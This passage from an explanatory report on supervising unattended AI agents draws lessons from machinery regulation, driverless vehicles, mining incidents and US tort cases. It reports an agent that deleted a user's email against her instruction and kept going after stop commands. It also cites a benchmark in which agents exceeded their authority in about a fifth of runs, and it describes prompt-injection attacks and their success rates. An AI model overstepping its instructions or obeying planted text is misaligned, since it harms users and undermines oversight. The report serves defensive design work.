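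The rate may also change after the operator sets the interval. ESMA warns that a series of small adjustments to a trading program can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. An operator who gives an agent a new tool or a faster model should therefore repeat the calculation, even if the task is the same.

### Checks by time, by count and by event

A fixed interval is the easiest kind to organise. Staff know when they will have to work, and an inspector can easily see whether they missed a check. But the agent may do nothing between two checks and a great deal between the next two.

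Counting actions deals with this better. The alerter formula is similar, but it uses distance travelled instead of a number of actions. The EU trading regulation is closer still. It requires a trading system to disable itself automatically after a set number of repeated executions and to stay disabled until a designated staff member re-enables it.

For the weekend agent, the gateway could hold all further live changes after the tenth until somebody had reviewed them. At the usual rate this would happen at 23:00 on Friday, or sooner in a burst. The agent could continue with the other 118 actions an hour that do not affect live systems, so a sleeping reviewer would delay only part of the work.

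The count has to reflect the size of each action. Trading programs often split a large order into many small ones, and ESMA considers limits on the small orders alone inadequate. It expects firms to check the original order and the running total as well, partly to catch a program stuck in a loop. By the same reasoning, a script that edits 500 live records should count as 500 changes.

Counting also misses harm that continues after the agent has stopped acting. If the agent puts the wrong price on a website at 19:00 on Friday, the firm may lose money all weekend even if the agent makes no further changes. A maximum time between checks is still necessary, as it was in the railway rule for slow trains.

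Checks triggered by events can bring a person in much sooner, for instance when an agent tries to use a credential that nobody issued for the job. They work only for events that somebody anticipated, and only if someone responds to the alert. Knight's 97 emails arrived in time but made no difference. To make warnings harder to ignore, ESMA recommends that traders should have to take an active step, such as re-entering the order, to dismiss a soft block, and that repeated warnings should alert the monitoring staff.

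The three methods work well together. The weekend firm could hold further live changes after every 10 until somebody checks, send alerts for suspicious events, and set a maximum time between checks based on harm that continues by itself. If a wrong price would cost $50 an hour and the firm could tolerate a loss of $600, the maximum would be 12 hours, or 11 hours and 40 minutes after subtracting the 20-minute response time. If there were no alerts, somebody would need to check 5 times over the weekend instead of 13. But the agent could make at most 60 live changes instead of 126, and the rest would wait for a person's approval.

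## What must a person who supervises machines from a distance be able to do?

Someone who checks on an agent five times over a weekend will probably do so from home, and may be supervising other agents too. Most older machinery rules assume that the person in charge can walk to the machine. Some newer rules cover driverless machines whose supervisor watches them on a screen and occasionally gives an order. They are more detailed about what the supervisor needs to see and what the machine should do when it loses contact.

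### The supervisor in EU machinery law

From 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces an older machinery directive. It mainly governs how manufacturers design and build machines, and lets member states add rules to protect the people who use the machines.

The regulation defines autonomous mobile machinery as mobile machinery with a mode in which it performs all its essential safety functions without an operator's permanent involvement. A driverless truck in a warehouse would be an example. The supervisor's surveillance is remote and "non permanent", so the regulation does not require anyone to watch the machine all the time.

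A supervisory function, where relevant, must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of how the machine is operating, where it is moving and whether its position is safe. It must also alert the supervisor to any current or imminent situation that is unforeseen or dangerous and needs intervention.

The supervisor can only order the machine to stop, start, or move to a safe position and state. These orders must work only when the supervisor can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and its protective devices are operational. The machine must also keep performing its own safety functions whatever the supervisor orders. If a supervisor presses "start" without noticing a person in the way, the order should therefore not override the machine's obstacle detection.

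The machine must not be able to operate unless the supervisory function is active. This is stricter than the British boiler guidance, where only the 72-hour level requires a shutdown if the link is lost. But the function can be active while nobody is paying attention. The provisions on supervisors do not require an alerter, set a response time or limit how many machines one person may supervise.

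The regulation has a separate rule for remote-controlled machinery, which a driver steers from a distance. The machine must stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if a safety-related part develops a fault, or if it does not receive a validation signal within a specified time. The validation signal works much like a dead-man control sent by radio.

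These rules do not cover software agents, because the regulation's definition of machinery requires at least one moving part. They are still a useful analogy, with one exception. Read literally, the regulation allows a supervisor to order a stop only while they can see the machine. That condition makes sense for starting a machine, but a supervisor whose dashboard has frozen has more reason than usual to stop an agent, so the stop should work without the dashboard.

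### California's driverless tractors

The EU regulation excludes most farm tractors, which have their own EU law. California largely rules out supervising a tractor remotely. Section 3441(b) of the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Operation of Agricultural Equipment* requires self-propelled farm equipment moving under its own power to have an operator stationed at the controls.

A narrow exception allows the operator of equipment that follows a furrow to walk alongside it. The operator must have a good view of its path and of any employees nearby, stay within 10 feet of the controls, and be able to reach them without climbing over anything. The equipment may go no faster than 2 miles per hour.

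Agri-Pulse, a farming news service, dates the rule to the 1970s and says regulators wanted to prevent rollovers and stop operators from jumping off moving tractors. Cal/OSHA, California's workplace safety agency, still applies it to self-driving tractors. According to a decision by the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which writes the state's safety rules, the agency argued that the requirement is clear even though it does not mention self-driving tractors. California's rules on driverless cars do not cover these tractors, because they apply on public roads and not to farm equipment on private land.

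Manufacturers have tried twice to change the rule. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board rejected the first petition, from the Association of Equipment Manufacturers, in May 2019. In August 2021, Cal/OSHA let two employers use a self-driving tractor experimentally, under conditions, for up to five years. Its maker, Monarch Tractor, then petitioned for a general change to the rule. The board rejected that petition in June 2022 by 4 votes to 3, according to *FWEDA* (2022), an equipment dealers' account of the decision.

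Cal/OSHA has since relaxed its position slightly. Agri-Pulse reports a memo that permits driverless tractors if no workers are in the "zone of danger", which in practice means empty fields. Board staff later proposed four options:

- allow only light, low-powered, slow machines in fields where people are working;
- require a safety driver or a nearby observer during testing;
- approve each machine before commercial use, and require prompt reports of accidents and near misses;
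- make no new rule, and keep granting exceptions case by case.

Farm groups objected that the first three would be slow. They called the existing ban absurd, since similar machines already run without a rider in parks and on roadsides, and argued that a driverless sprayer keeps workers away from pesticides. A union representative on the advisory committee wanted more information on incidents and near misses. The committee had found almost no hard data on injuries, largely because accident reports do not distinguish autonomous tractors from ordinary ones, and this lack of data weakens both sides' claims about safety.

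In December 2025, *California Advocacy* (2025), an update from the manufacturers' association AEM, said the Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board was signalling a "reset". The board's *Notice of Advisory Committee Meetings* scheduled a first stakeholder meeting on autonomous farm equipment for 1 December 2026. The requirement for an operator at the controls therefore remains, more than seven years after the board rejected the first petition.

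The memo's approach may be more useful for agents than the original rule. It allows the operator to be elsewhere if nobody is close enough to the machine to get hurt. A coding agent working on a disposable copy of a system, with no customer data and no way to reach the live one, is like a tractor in an empty field. It needs much less supervision than the same agent working on a database that customers are using.

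### Driverless cars

Driverless cars usually share the road with other people, so the laws that permit them rely on remote supervision. Germany, the United Kingdom and California differ on who is responsible for that supervision.

Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required a "technical supervisor", a natural person who can switch off the automated driving function and approve manoeuvres. If the car cannot continue without breaking a traffic rule, for example because an obstacle blocks its lane, it can propose a manoeuvre and send the supervisor the information needed to judge it. The car must not carry out a manoeuvre that would endanger people, even if the supervisor has approved it. If the radio link breaks, the car must enter a "minimal-risk condition", normally by stopping somewhere safe. The supervisor must switch the function off without delay when the car signals that this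 is necessary, but the Act does not specify a number of seconds.

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for companies to be licensed as operators of vehicles that have no responsible user on board. The operator is generally responsible for detecting and dealing with problems during a journey. The Act leaves most of the detail, including how operators should staff this work, to regulations and licences.

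California's AB 1777 mostly addresses what emergency services need. From July 2026, manufacturers of cars operating without a human on board must provide a voice link so police and firefighters beside a car can talk to a remote human operator. If emergency officials tell a manufacturer to keep its cars out of an area, the manufacturer has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area.

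None of the three statutes limits how many vehicles one person may supervise. The German procedure for approving manoeuvres seems the best model for agents, because the supervisor only has to judge one proposed action, with the relevant facts on the screen, rather than steer the vehicle.

Stopping safely can be harder than these laws suggest. NSPE's *The Engineer’s Duty in the Age of Industrial AI* (2026), an article for professional engineers by Steve Yates, describes an accident in San Francisco in October 2023. A robotaxi run by Cruise hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped but did not detect that she was underneath, then pulled over to the kerb, dragging her more than 20 feet. The car had a working connection throughout. The first stop was probably right, but the car injured her further when it moved again without anyone checking what was under it.

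### The truck that started again

A similar problem occurred in August 2023 on a circuit of driverless trucks at Goonyella Riverside, an open-cut coal mine in Queensland. The Queensland Coal Mines Inspectorate described it in its *Incident periodical* (2023) without naming the mine, which Mining Monthly identified in *Implications of an autonomous truck incident*.

The trucks worked with a human-operated excavator. When the circuit lost communications, the operator rested the bucket on the ground and left the cab. One truck was already in position beside the excavator. The link came back while the operator was returning to the cab, and the truck started reversing towards the excavator. The operator could not move the boom out of the way in time, and the collision damaged a hydraulic cylinder on the excavator's arm. Nobody was hurt.

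The inspectorate's account listed questions for other mines to discuss but did not give a cause. The questions included whether an alarm sounds before trucks start up after an outage, whether someone must first contact the operators on the circuit, and whether excavators could detect that the operator is not in the seat.

Regaining the link seems to have been more dangerous than losing it. The trucks were still, so leaving the cab may have looked reasonable. The truck then resumed a movement suited to conditions before the outage, and apparently nothing in the system registered that a person was now on foot nearby. Yates asks what authority governed the truck's return to autonomous operation, but the published accounts contain no answer.

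The European Union's machinery regulation would not always require a person to authorise such a restart. It generally requires a deliberate human action to restart a machine after any stoppage, but a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. The loss or return of a network connection must not create a hazard either. A truck reversing towards somebody on foot would break both rules, but the manufacturer would have to foresee that people might move during an outage.

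The same thing can happen with an agent. Suppose one loses its connection at 21:00 on Friday, just before it sends a command to restore an old version of a price list. A colleague notices the wrong prices, corrects them by hand at 22:00 and goes to bed. The connection returns at 23:00, the agent sends the waiting command, and the old prices replace the colleague's corrections.

Outages like this are foreseeable. Yates calculates that a network with 99.9% uptime can be down for about 8 hours and 46 minutes a year. An operator could let the agent resume reading and drafting on its own, since this is unlikely to hurt anyone. But the gateway should discard any changes to live systems that were waiting when the link failed. Before the agent makes new changes, a person should review what happened during the outage and separately authorise the restart.

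### An inbox that its owner could not protect

Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, could not even stop her agent. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her posts about it. On 23 February 2026 she gave OpenClaw access to her real email account and asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she told it to. The same routine had worked for weeks on a test inbox.

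The real inbox was much larger, and the agent began deleting messages. Yue told it to stop, but it carried on. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she had to run to the computer it was running on.

The software probably lost the instruction to wait when it had to condense a large volume of email to fit within the model's limited memory. When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence about what went wrong, because her question had just reminded the model of the instruction.

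Yue's messages telling the agent to stop, like her original instruction, could work only if the model followed them. At the computer, she could stop the program itself. A remote stop also needs to end the program, and cancel its credentials, without involving the model. Yue might have been able to withdraw the agent's access to the account from her phone, if the email provider allowed it, but an owner would need to set this up and practise it before an emergency.

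Practising on a test inbox may also mislead an operator if it is much smaller than the real one. The operator should test the stop while the agent is working quickly through a realistic amount of material.

### Five powers

The rules and accidents together suggest that a remote supervisor needs five powers. The rules are least explicit about the power to confirm that a stop has worked, but the EU requirement for a complete and accurate view of the machine's movement would normally make this possible.

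| Power | Why it matters | What it could mean for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| See the current state | A supervisor without an accurate view cannot judge which order is safe | A live list of completed and waiting actions, compared with outside records |
| Receive alarms | The supervisor is not watching all the time | Alerts from a separate monitor, loud enough to wake someone |
| Stop | Yue's messages did not stop the agent | A button on a phone that ends the program and cancels its credentials |
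| Confirm the stop | An order may arrive without taking effect | Records from the bank, database or email provider showing no further activity |
| Authorise the restart | People and conditions can change during a stoppage, as at Goonyella | A separate decision, after reviewing what changed |

One person does not have to hold all the powers, but whoever can stop the agent must also be able to confirm that it has stopped. Otherwise, they may stop supervising it while it is still running.

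The list also helps find gaps. For example, an operator who receives alerts by email but has to drive to the office to act on them cannot stop the agent remotely. The EU regulation's requirement that a remote control clearly identify the machine it controls is also worth copying, because someone supervising ten agents at 03:00 could easily stop the wrong one.

### How many agents can one person supervise?

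Since the machinery regulation and the three road statutes set no number, an operator has to work one out. The simplest approach is to add up the time that alarms take. If each agent raises *a* alarms an hour and each alarm takes *m* minutes to deal with, then *N* agents need *N* × *a* × *m* minutes of attention every hour. One person can keep up only if:

N × a × m < 60, which means N < 60/(a × m)

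Suppose each agent raises an alarm every two hours on average, and the supervisor needs six minutes to read it, decide what to do and confirm the result. Each agent then takes up three minutes an hour, so twenty agents would fill the whole hour.

Twenty would still be far too many, because alarms do not arrive at regular intervals. If two come together, the second has to wait. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average wait as *m* × *b*/(1 − *b*), where *b* is the fraction of time the supervisor is busy. The formula assumes that alarms arrive at random, that some take much longer to handle than others, and that the supervisor handles them in the order they arrive.

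| Agents | Supervisor's time taken up | Average wait before an alarm gets attention | Alarms that wait more than 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 2 minutes | 7% |
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 22% |
| 16 | 80% | 24 minutes | 57% |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour 54 minutes | 87% |

Going from 16 agents to 19 increases the work by less than a fifth but makes the average wait almost five times as long. An operator who checked only whether the supervisor had spare time would miss this.

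How much the wait matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. If it stops all risky work when it raises an alarm, a 24-minute wait mostly delays the work. If it continues, the wait adds to the response time, which shortens the safe interval between checks. At 20 live changes an hour, that interval was already only 10 minutes, so with an extra 24 minutes of waiting, no interval would be short enough.

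The calculation is also too optimistic when alarms have a common cause. All the agents may depend on the same network or database, as the trucks at Goonyella depended on the same communications. If ten agents raised an alarm at once, the last would wait 54 minutes. The supervisor must therefore be able to stop them all with one command, as a trading firm can cancel all its orders, and should restart them one at a time.

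Routine checks also take time. If each of ten agents needed five 20-minute checks over the weekend, the checks would take 16 hours and 40 minutes, or about a quarter of the 63 hours. That is on top of the half already spent on alarms, and several people would have to share the shifts.

The operator should measure the alarm rate with its own agents, because the rate can vary a great deal. SmarterArticles reports that Zhang and colleagues published a benchmark in October 2026 that tested whether agents exceed the authority their users give them. Four models, each with two levels of reasoning effort and three kinds of surrounding software, attempted 286 tasks. The agent did at least one thing the user had not authorised in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs, with a range from 10.5% for the best combination of model, effort and software to 26.6% for the worst.

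Zhang and colleagues built the tasks around situations that tempt agents to overstep, so ordinary work would probably produce lower figures. But if each run that overstepped raised one alarm, moving from the best combination to the worst would multiply the alarms by about two and a half, and a supervisor who could handle ten agents could then handle only four with the same workload. Agents that were better at finishing tasks were no less likely to overstep, so a firm should not assume that a more capable model will let one person supervise more agents.

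Reducing unnecessary alarms would help, as it did in the cruise ship trial that cut alerts by almost half. If the firm halved its alarm rate without losing any important alarms, one person could supervise twice as many agents with the same average wait. Raising the thresholds would also reduce alarms, but the supervisor might then not learn of a serious problem until the next routine check.

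## Who answers when an outsider meddles with an unattended machine?

Someone supervising several agents from home mostly watches for the agents' own mistakes. But a stranger can also cause harm by meddling with an unattended machine, since nobody is there to send the stranger away. If the person harmed can't find the stranger, or the stranger has no money, that person has good reason to sue the machine's operator instead.

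Most of the relevant law comes from American cases that did not involve software. They were about children on railway property, thieves in unlocked vehicles and burglars shot by traps.

### Children and the unlocked turntable

A railway turntable is a short section of track that rotates to turn a locomotive around. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Railroad Company v. Stout* arose after six-year-old Henry Stout and two older boys went to play on one that belonged to the Sioux City and Pacific Railroad. It stood in the open, about a quarter of a mile from the station, in a settlement of 100 to 150 people. It was unattended, its latch was broken and it turned easily. Two of the boys began to turn it, and as Henry tried to climb on, the turntable crushed his foot against the end of the fixed rail.

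The trial judge told the jury that the company was negligent only if an unguarded turntable in that place was likely to injure children and the company had reason to expect them there. An employee had seen boys playing on the turntable and forbidden it, but had not told the staff in charge. Although witnesses testified that railways did not usually lock or guard turntables, the jury awarded Henry $7,500.

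The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in January 1874, though lawyers usually cite the case as 1873. It held that a railway could be liable for negligence even towards trespassers, and that the law expects a child to show only a child's caution.

In 1875 the Minnesota Supreme Court decided another turntable case, *Keffe v. Milwaukee & St. Paul Railway*. Landowners owe more care to people they invite, and the court reasoned that a tempting plaything affects a small child much as an express invitation affects an adult. Lawyers usually trace the name "attractive nuisance" to this decision.

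Other courts were less receptive, and the U.S. Supreme Court narrowed the federal rule in *United Zinc Co. v. Britt* (1922). Two brothers aged eight and eleven had died after entering a pool on the site of a demolished chemical plant in Kansas. The water looked clear, but the company knew it contained sulphuric acid and zinc sulphate. Justice Holmes accepted that a tempting danger might count as an invitation to a young child, but only if it had drawn the child onto the land. There was no evidence that the pool had done so, and the company won. Three dissenting justices would have left the question to the jury.

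The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, later set out a broader version in section 339 of its *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Courts often follow the Restatement, but it is not legislation. Under section 339, the danger need not be what lured the child onto the land. A landowner is liable if an artificial condition on the land injures a trespassing child and all five of these conditions hold:

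- the owner knows, or has reason to know, that children are likely to trespass there;
- the owner knows, or has reason to know, of the condition and should realise that it poses an unreasonable risk of death or serious injury to them;
- the children are too young to discover the condition or understand the risk;
- the condition's usefulness to the owner and the burden of removing the danger are slight compared with the risk;
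- the owner fails to take reasonable care to remove the danger or protect the children.

California made the doctrine part of its general law of negligence. In *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), its Supreme Court largely replaced the separate rules for guests and trespassers with a single duty of reasonable care. Courts now consider a child's age and the temptation when they apply that duty.

### Keys left in vehicles

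The leading case on keys left in vehicles is the D.C. Circuit's *Ross v. Hartman* (1943). A driver left a truck in a public alley in Washington, with the key in the ignition, so that a garage attendant could put it away for the night. The driver apparently told no one it was there. Within two hours an unknown person drove it off and negligently ran over Ross, who sued the truck's owner.

The same court had rejected a very similar claim in 1916. It held that a third person's wrongful act broke the chain of causation, so leaving the vehicle unlocked was not a "proximate" cause of the injury, meaning one close enough for legal liability.

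In 1943 the court overruled that decision, relying heavily on a local ordinance that required drivers to lock unattended vehicles. It reasoned that the ordinance existed to protect people in the streets, because an unlocked truck is not much more likely to be stolen than an unlocked bicycle, but a thief can do far more harm with it. Breaking such a safety rule was negligence, and Ross had suffered the harm the rule was meant to prevent, so the thief's probable crime was "immaterial". The court added that liability would discourage people from leaving vehicles unlocked, and that it was fairer to put the cost on whoever created the risk than on an innocent victim.

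The court said that, without an ordinance, whether leaving a car unlocked is negligent depends on the circumstances. One circumstance that can matter is how hard the machine is to set moving. Commercial Motor's *Leaving a Lorry Unattended* (1915) describes an English case about a steam lorry left in a street, which nobody could set moving without removing a safety pin and working three levers. The judge found no evidence of negligence and contrasted the lorry with an unattended horse, which might start off on its own.

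In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), the Supreme Court of California took a narrower view than the Washington court, holding that the owner of a stolen car owed no duty to the person the thief had injured. A statute on keys might have created a duty, but the San Francisco ordinance, by its own terms, had no bearing on civil claims. The court reasoned that even an owner who should have foreseen the theft had no particular reason to expect the thief to drive badly, and could lawfully have lent the car to someone just as careless.

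A year later, in *Richardson v. Ham* (1955), the same court reached the opposite result for a bulldozer. Young men who had been drinking started the unlocked bulldozer at night and could not stop it, and it injured people and damaged property. The court held that the owner had a duty to guard against meddling, because a runaway bulldozer is extremely dangerous and the owner could foresee that someone was likely to tamper with it.

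Not all judges in Washington accepted *Ross* either. In the D.C. Circuit's *Schaff v. R. W. Claxton, Inc* (1944), a driver left the keys in a truck beside a restaurant while making a delivery. When the case came back in 1948 as *R. W. Claxton, Inc. v. Schaff*, the majority upheld the judgment, apparently on the basis of *Ross*. Justice Clark dissented and deplored the earlier ruling.

An owner's liability also has limits. In *Casey v. Corson and Gruman Company*, someone took a truck from its owner's lot in Washington and crashed it in Virginia, south of Petersburg, apparently many hours later. The court held that the owner's alleged negligence was too remote from the crash in time, place and circumstances.

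### Traps for intruders

Spring guns are a different case, because their owners set them to hurt people. Edward and Bertha Briney owned an empty farmhouse that intruders had broken into repeatedly for ten years. They tied a loaded shotgun to a bed and wired its trigger to the bedroom door. Marvin Katko, who had broken in to steal old bottles and jars, opened the door and lost much of his lower leg to the shot. A jury awarded him $20,000 in compensation and $10,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court of Iowa upheld the judgment in *Katko v. Briney* (1971).

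The court relied on a principle in the first *Restatement of Torts* that a landowner may not do indirectly, through a mechanical device, what they could not lawfully do in person. The Brineys could not lawfully have shot a bottle thief who threatened nobody, so they could not set a gun to do it. Under the same principle, a warning sign would not have made the gun lawful. One justice dissented, mainly because the jury was not asked whether the couple intended to injure anyone or only to frighten them. The Iowa Code's *Spring guns and traps* (2017) now makes it a crime to set a trap that can seriously injure whoever springs it.

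*The Spring Shotgun Case, and What it Tells Us About Security Robots* (Meyerowitz, 2019) raises the same issue for robots that guard property. For a software agent, the closest equivalent is retaliation. Suppose an operator tells an agent to break into the computer of anyone who attacks it and delete their files. This would generally be illegal for the operator to do by hand, and leaving it to the agent should not make it legal. The agent could also delete the wrong person's files, since attackers often work through other people's computers. In one of the older cases cited in *Katko*, a spring gun similarly killed a policeman who had opened a shop's unlocked front door.

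Locking an attacker out is more like boarding up a window than setting a spring gun, and *Katko* gives no reason to avoid it. The spring gun cases add little for operators who never meant to hurt anyone, which is nearly all of them.

### Agents with exposed controls

A stranger can meddle with an agent most directly through its control panel, often a web page where the operator gives it orders. The best public evidence concerns OpenClaw, the agent that deleted Summer Yue's email. *OpenClaw in the Wild*, a survey by the internet-scanning company Censys, found 21,639 copies exposed to the public internet on 31 January 2026. The security firm SecurityScorecard then counted 40,214, according to TechRadar's *'The math is simple'*. By 12 February the figure was above 135,000, according to *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026).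 *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites reports of more than 500,000 in late March.

These counts used different methods, so they are a poor guide to how fast the number grew. Techzine reports that SecurityScorecard's total rose from about 24,000 to about 40,000 during its investigation, but SecurityScorecard also changed how it identified the agents in that time. An exposed agent is not necessarily easy to take over. The reports cited in *ASTELD* described about 15,000 (3%) of the half million agents exposed in late March as directly exploitable through known flaws. More recent counts might be quite different.

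MITRE (2026), a US non-profit that catalogues attacks on AI systems, describes a security researcher who found hundreds of exposed OpenClaw control panels and gained access to credentials through them. The OECD's *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026) reports that attackers were already exploiting OpenClaw agents and causing data breaches, but it is weaker evidence because it is an AI-generated summary of news coverage.

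The tools that agents use can also be exposed to outsiders. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 servers that connected agents to databases, files and other tools and that anyone could reach over the internet in July 2026. Of the 414 that Padilla tested fully, 91.8% lacked OAuth, a common login standard, though some may have used another kind of login. Across the 640 servers, Padilla found 687 tools that could run system commands without any access controls.

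It is sometimes unclear whether the operator or the developer exposed an agent to outsiders. Techzine reports that OpenClaw's default settings made it reachable from the public internet, and that SecurityScorecard thought they should have limited it to the user's own machine. Censys reports that the defaults did limit it, and that some users chose to expose it. They may have examined different versions. If the default settings were unsafe, an injured person would have a better argument against the developer. An operator who overrode a safe default is more like the driver in *Ross*.

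### Instructions planted in what the agent reads

An outsider may not need access to an AI agent's controls to meddle with it. In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and an agent that reads it treats them as orders. *Explaining prompt injection* (Rijo, 2026) attributes this to language models receiving their input as a single sequence of text, in which nothing reliably separates the developer's instructions from material the model is only supposed to read.

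*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a harmless demonstration in which two AI assistants received an algebra quiz with five visible questions and a sixth in text that a human reader could not see. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the hidden problem anyway.

Criminals have started to use the technique. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, July 2026) reports that the security firm Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to manipulate agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) describes criminals developing tools for these attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, October 2026) reports on phishing emails designed to fool both a human reader and an AI assistant.

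How often the attacks work depends heavily on the model and the setting. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a large public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in the agent's final reply to the user. In one scenario, an email assistant had to mark an urgent deadline as read and omit it from its summary. About 3% of attempts succeeded overall, from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro.

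Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause. A real attacker often would not have this information, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange. *INFUSE* (2026), an October benchmark, found a higher average rate of 19.6% across 19 models, many of them small or old. The highest rate was 41.9%, for a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Even a failed attack can disrupt an agent's work. Claude Haiku 4.5 was compromised in only 8.4% of runs, but the share of its ordinary tasks that it completed fell from 75% to about 53% under attack.

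Even when each attack is unlikely to succeed, the chance that at least one does can become large over a long absence. Suppose the weekend agent reads 20 emails with planted instructions, and each has the same independent chance of success. At 0.5% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. At 8.5%, it is about 83%.

An agent that resists one attack will often resist similar ones, so real attempts are not fully independent. VentureBeat reports tests of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in which a first attempt on an agent operating a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would have succeeded within 24 tries 99% of the time. In the tests, at least one succeeded within 200 tries 78.6% of the time without safeguards and 57.1% of the time with them. In a restricted coding environment,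 all 200 attempts failed.

Models have improved since then. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) describes Claude Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on an external prompt injection benchmark. But an operator cannot assume that any model will resist every attack, and the agent's final reply may not reveal a successful one. The agent therefore still needs limits outside the model.

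### Which cases fit best?

The parties in these cases differ more than the machines do:

| Situation | Who meddles | Who is usually hurt | What the owner did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attractive nuisance | A child who does not understand the danger | The child | Left a dangerous thing where children were likely to find it |
| Keys in vehicles | Usually an adult, often a thief | A bystander | Left the vehicle easy to take |
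| Spring guns | An intruder | The intruder | Set a device to injure people |
| Misused agents | Usually an adult who intends harm | The operator, its customers or strangers | Left the agent easy to control or manipulate |

The attractive nuisance doctrine is a poor match for hijacked agents. It excuses a child's trespass because the child is too young to understand the danger, but someone who hijacks an agent usually understands what they are doing. The doctrine also compensates the person who meddled, whereas a claim against an agent's operator would normally come from someone else.

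In a prompt injection, the agent is more like the child than the attacker is. Holmes wrote of children who follow a bait "as mechanically as a fish", and an agent that follows hidden instructions does something similar. But the law protected Henry Stout because he was injured, and an agent has no legal claim of its own.

*Stout* is still useful on common practice, because the railway lost even though railways did not usually lock their turntables. An operator who left a control panel open probably could not escape liability just by showing that thousands of others had done the same.

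The cases about keys left in vehicles match an exposed control panel much better. In both, the owner leaves a powerful machine ready for use, and an unauthorised person harms somebody else with it. The steam lorry case suggests that the number of barriers matters. A panel with no login is like a truck with the key in the switch, while one that requires a password and a physical security key is more like the lorry.

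Prompt injection fits the key cases less neatly, because the attacker never takes the key. The operator leaves the agent running and sends it to read what strangers have written. An agent that acts on whatever it reads is perhaps closer to the judge's unattended horse, which could set off on its own. The operator also can't keep strangers away from the agent if its job is to answer their emails. Reasonable care would then mostly concern the agent's permissions, which have no direct equivalent in the key cases.

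The comparison is weakest on the ordinance, which was the strongest point in *Ross*. The rules on removing keys from forklifts and reversers from trains do not cover agents. Without a rule that does, an injured person would have to rely on ordinary negligence, and a court that followed *Richards* might find no duty at all.

But the reasoning in *Richards* applies poorly to agents. A car thief may drive well, whereas somebody who takes over a stranger's agent is quite likely to misuse it. An agent with administrator rights and a payment account seems closer to the bulldozer in *Richardson*, although that case depended on physical danger. The comparison is weaker for an agent that can only read public web pages.

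### Criminal intervention

The operator's most obvious defence is that a criminal caused the harm. This has some force, because courts may be more reluctant to blame an owner for a deliberate attack than for a thief's bad driving, and the thief in *Ross* was careless and did not set out to run anyone over.

*Ross* answers part of this objection by citing an earlier case, *Janof v. Newsom*. An employment agency violated a statute by recommending a servant without investigating the servant's references, and the servant robbed the employer. The court held the agency responsible even though the robbery was deliberate, because the risk of such wrongdoing was what made the agency negligent. An operator who leaves a control panel open is careless for much the same reason.

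The same court, the D.C. Circuit, applied similar reasoning to a building's keys in *Kendall v. Gore Properties, Inc.* (1956). It held that a tenant could expect the landlord not to hand keys to a stranger or guard them negligently. A firm whose agent holds its customers' passwords is in a position comparable to the landlord's. But the landlord and the employment agency each had an existing relationship with the victim, so these cases help a firm's customers more than they help strangers.

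The public warnings of 2026 also make it harder to call an attack unforeseeable. An operator who started an agent in November could have read about exposed control panels in February, fraudulent websites in July and phishing emails in October. A judge might still accept that a particular attack was too unusual to expect.

Delay could help the operator, as it did in *Casey*. If a thief copies a password from an exposed agent and uses it six months later, after many other people have handled it, a court might find the harm too remote. Physical distance should matter less for an agent than for a truck, because an agent can cause harm on another continent within seconds of an attack.

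### Financial loss

In *Ross*, a truck struck a person, and the court stressed that the ordinance protected safety in the streets. An agent that obeys a hidden instruction to send cryptocurrency causes financial loss but no physical injury. Many courts refuse to award negligence damages for purely financial loss, partly because one mistake can cost a very large number of people money.

In *Janof*, the employer recovered for a robbery, so courts do not confine this kind of liability to bodily injury. But a robbery takes property from a particular victim, and the agency had broken a statute meant to protect its clients. A supplier who loses business because an agent has corrupted someone else's price list would have a much harder case.

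Other areas of law may cover part of the gap. If a contract requires the firm to protect a customer's money or records, the customer can sue for breach without showing physical damage. If personal data leaks, data protection law may apply. *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*, a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, warns that poorly managed agents can process personal data unlawfully.

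Often the money will belong to the operator, who might have a claim against the attacker or perhaps the developer but cannot sue themselves. Strangers to the firm are in the worst position. If a hijacked agent emails a stranger and tricks them into sending money to a criminal, they have no contract with the firm, no physical injury and, in most places, no statute like the one in *Ross* to rely on.

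## Can people keep watch over an agent for hours?

An operator worried about hidden instructions or the agent's own mistakes might ask somebody to watch the agent all night. Machinery rules that require attendance mostly assume that an attentive person can stay attentive. Psychologists have tested that assumption since the 1940s, and their results suggest that people have trouble staying attentive to a machine that rarely goes wrong.

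### Mackworth's clock

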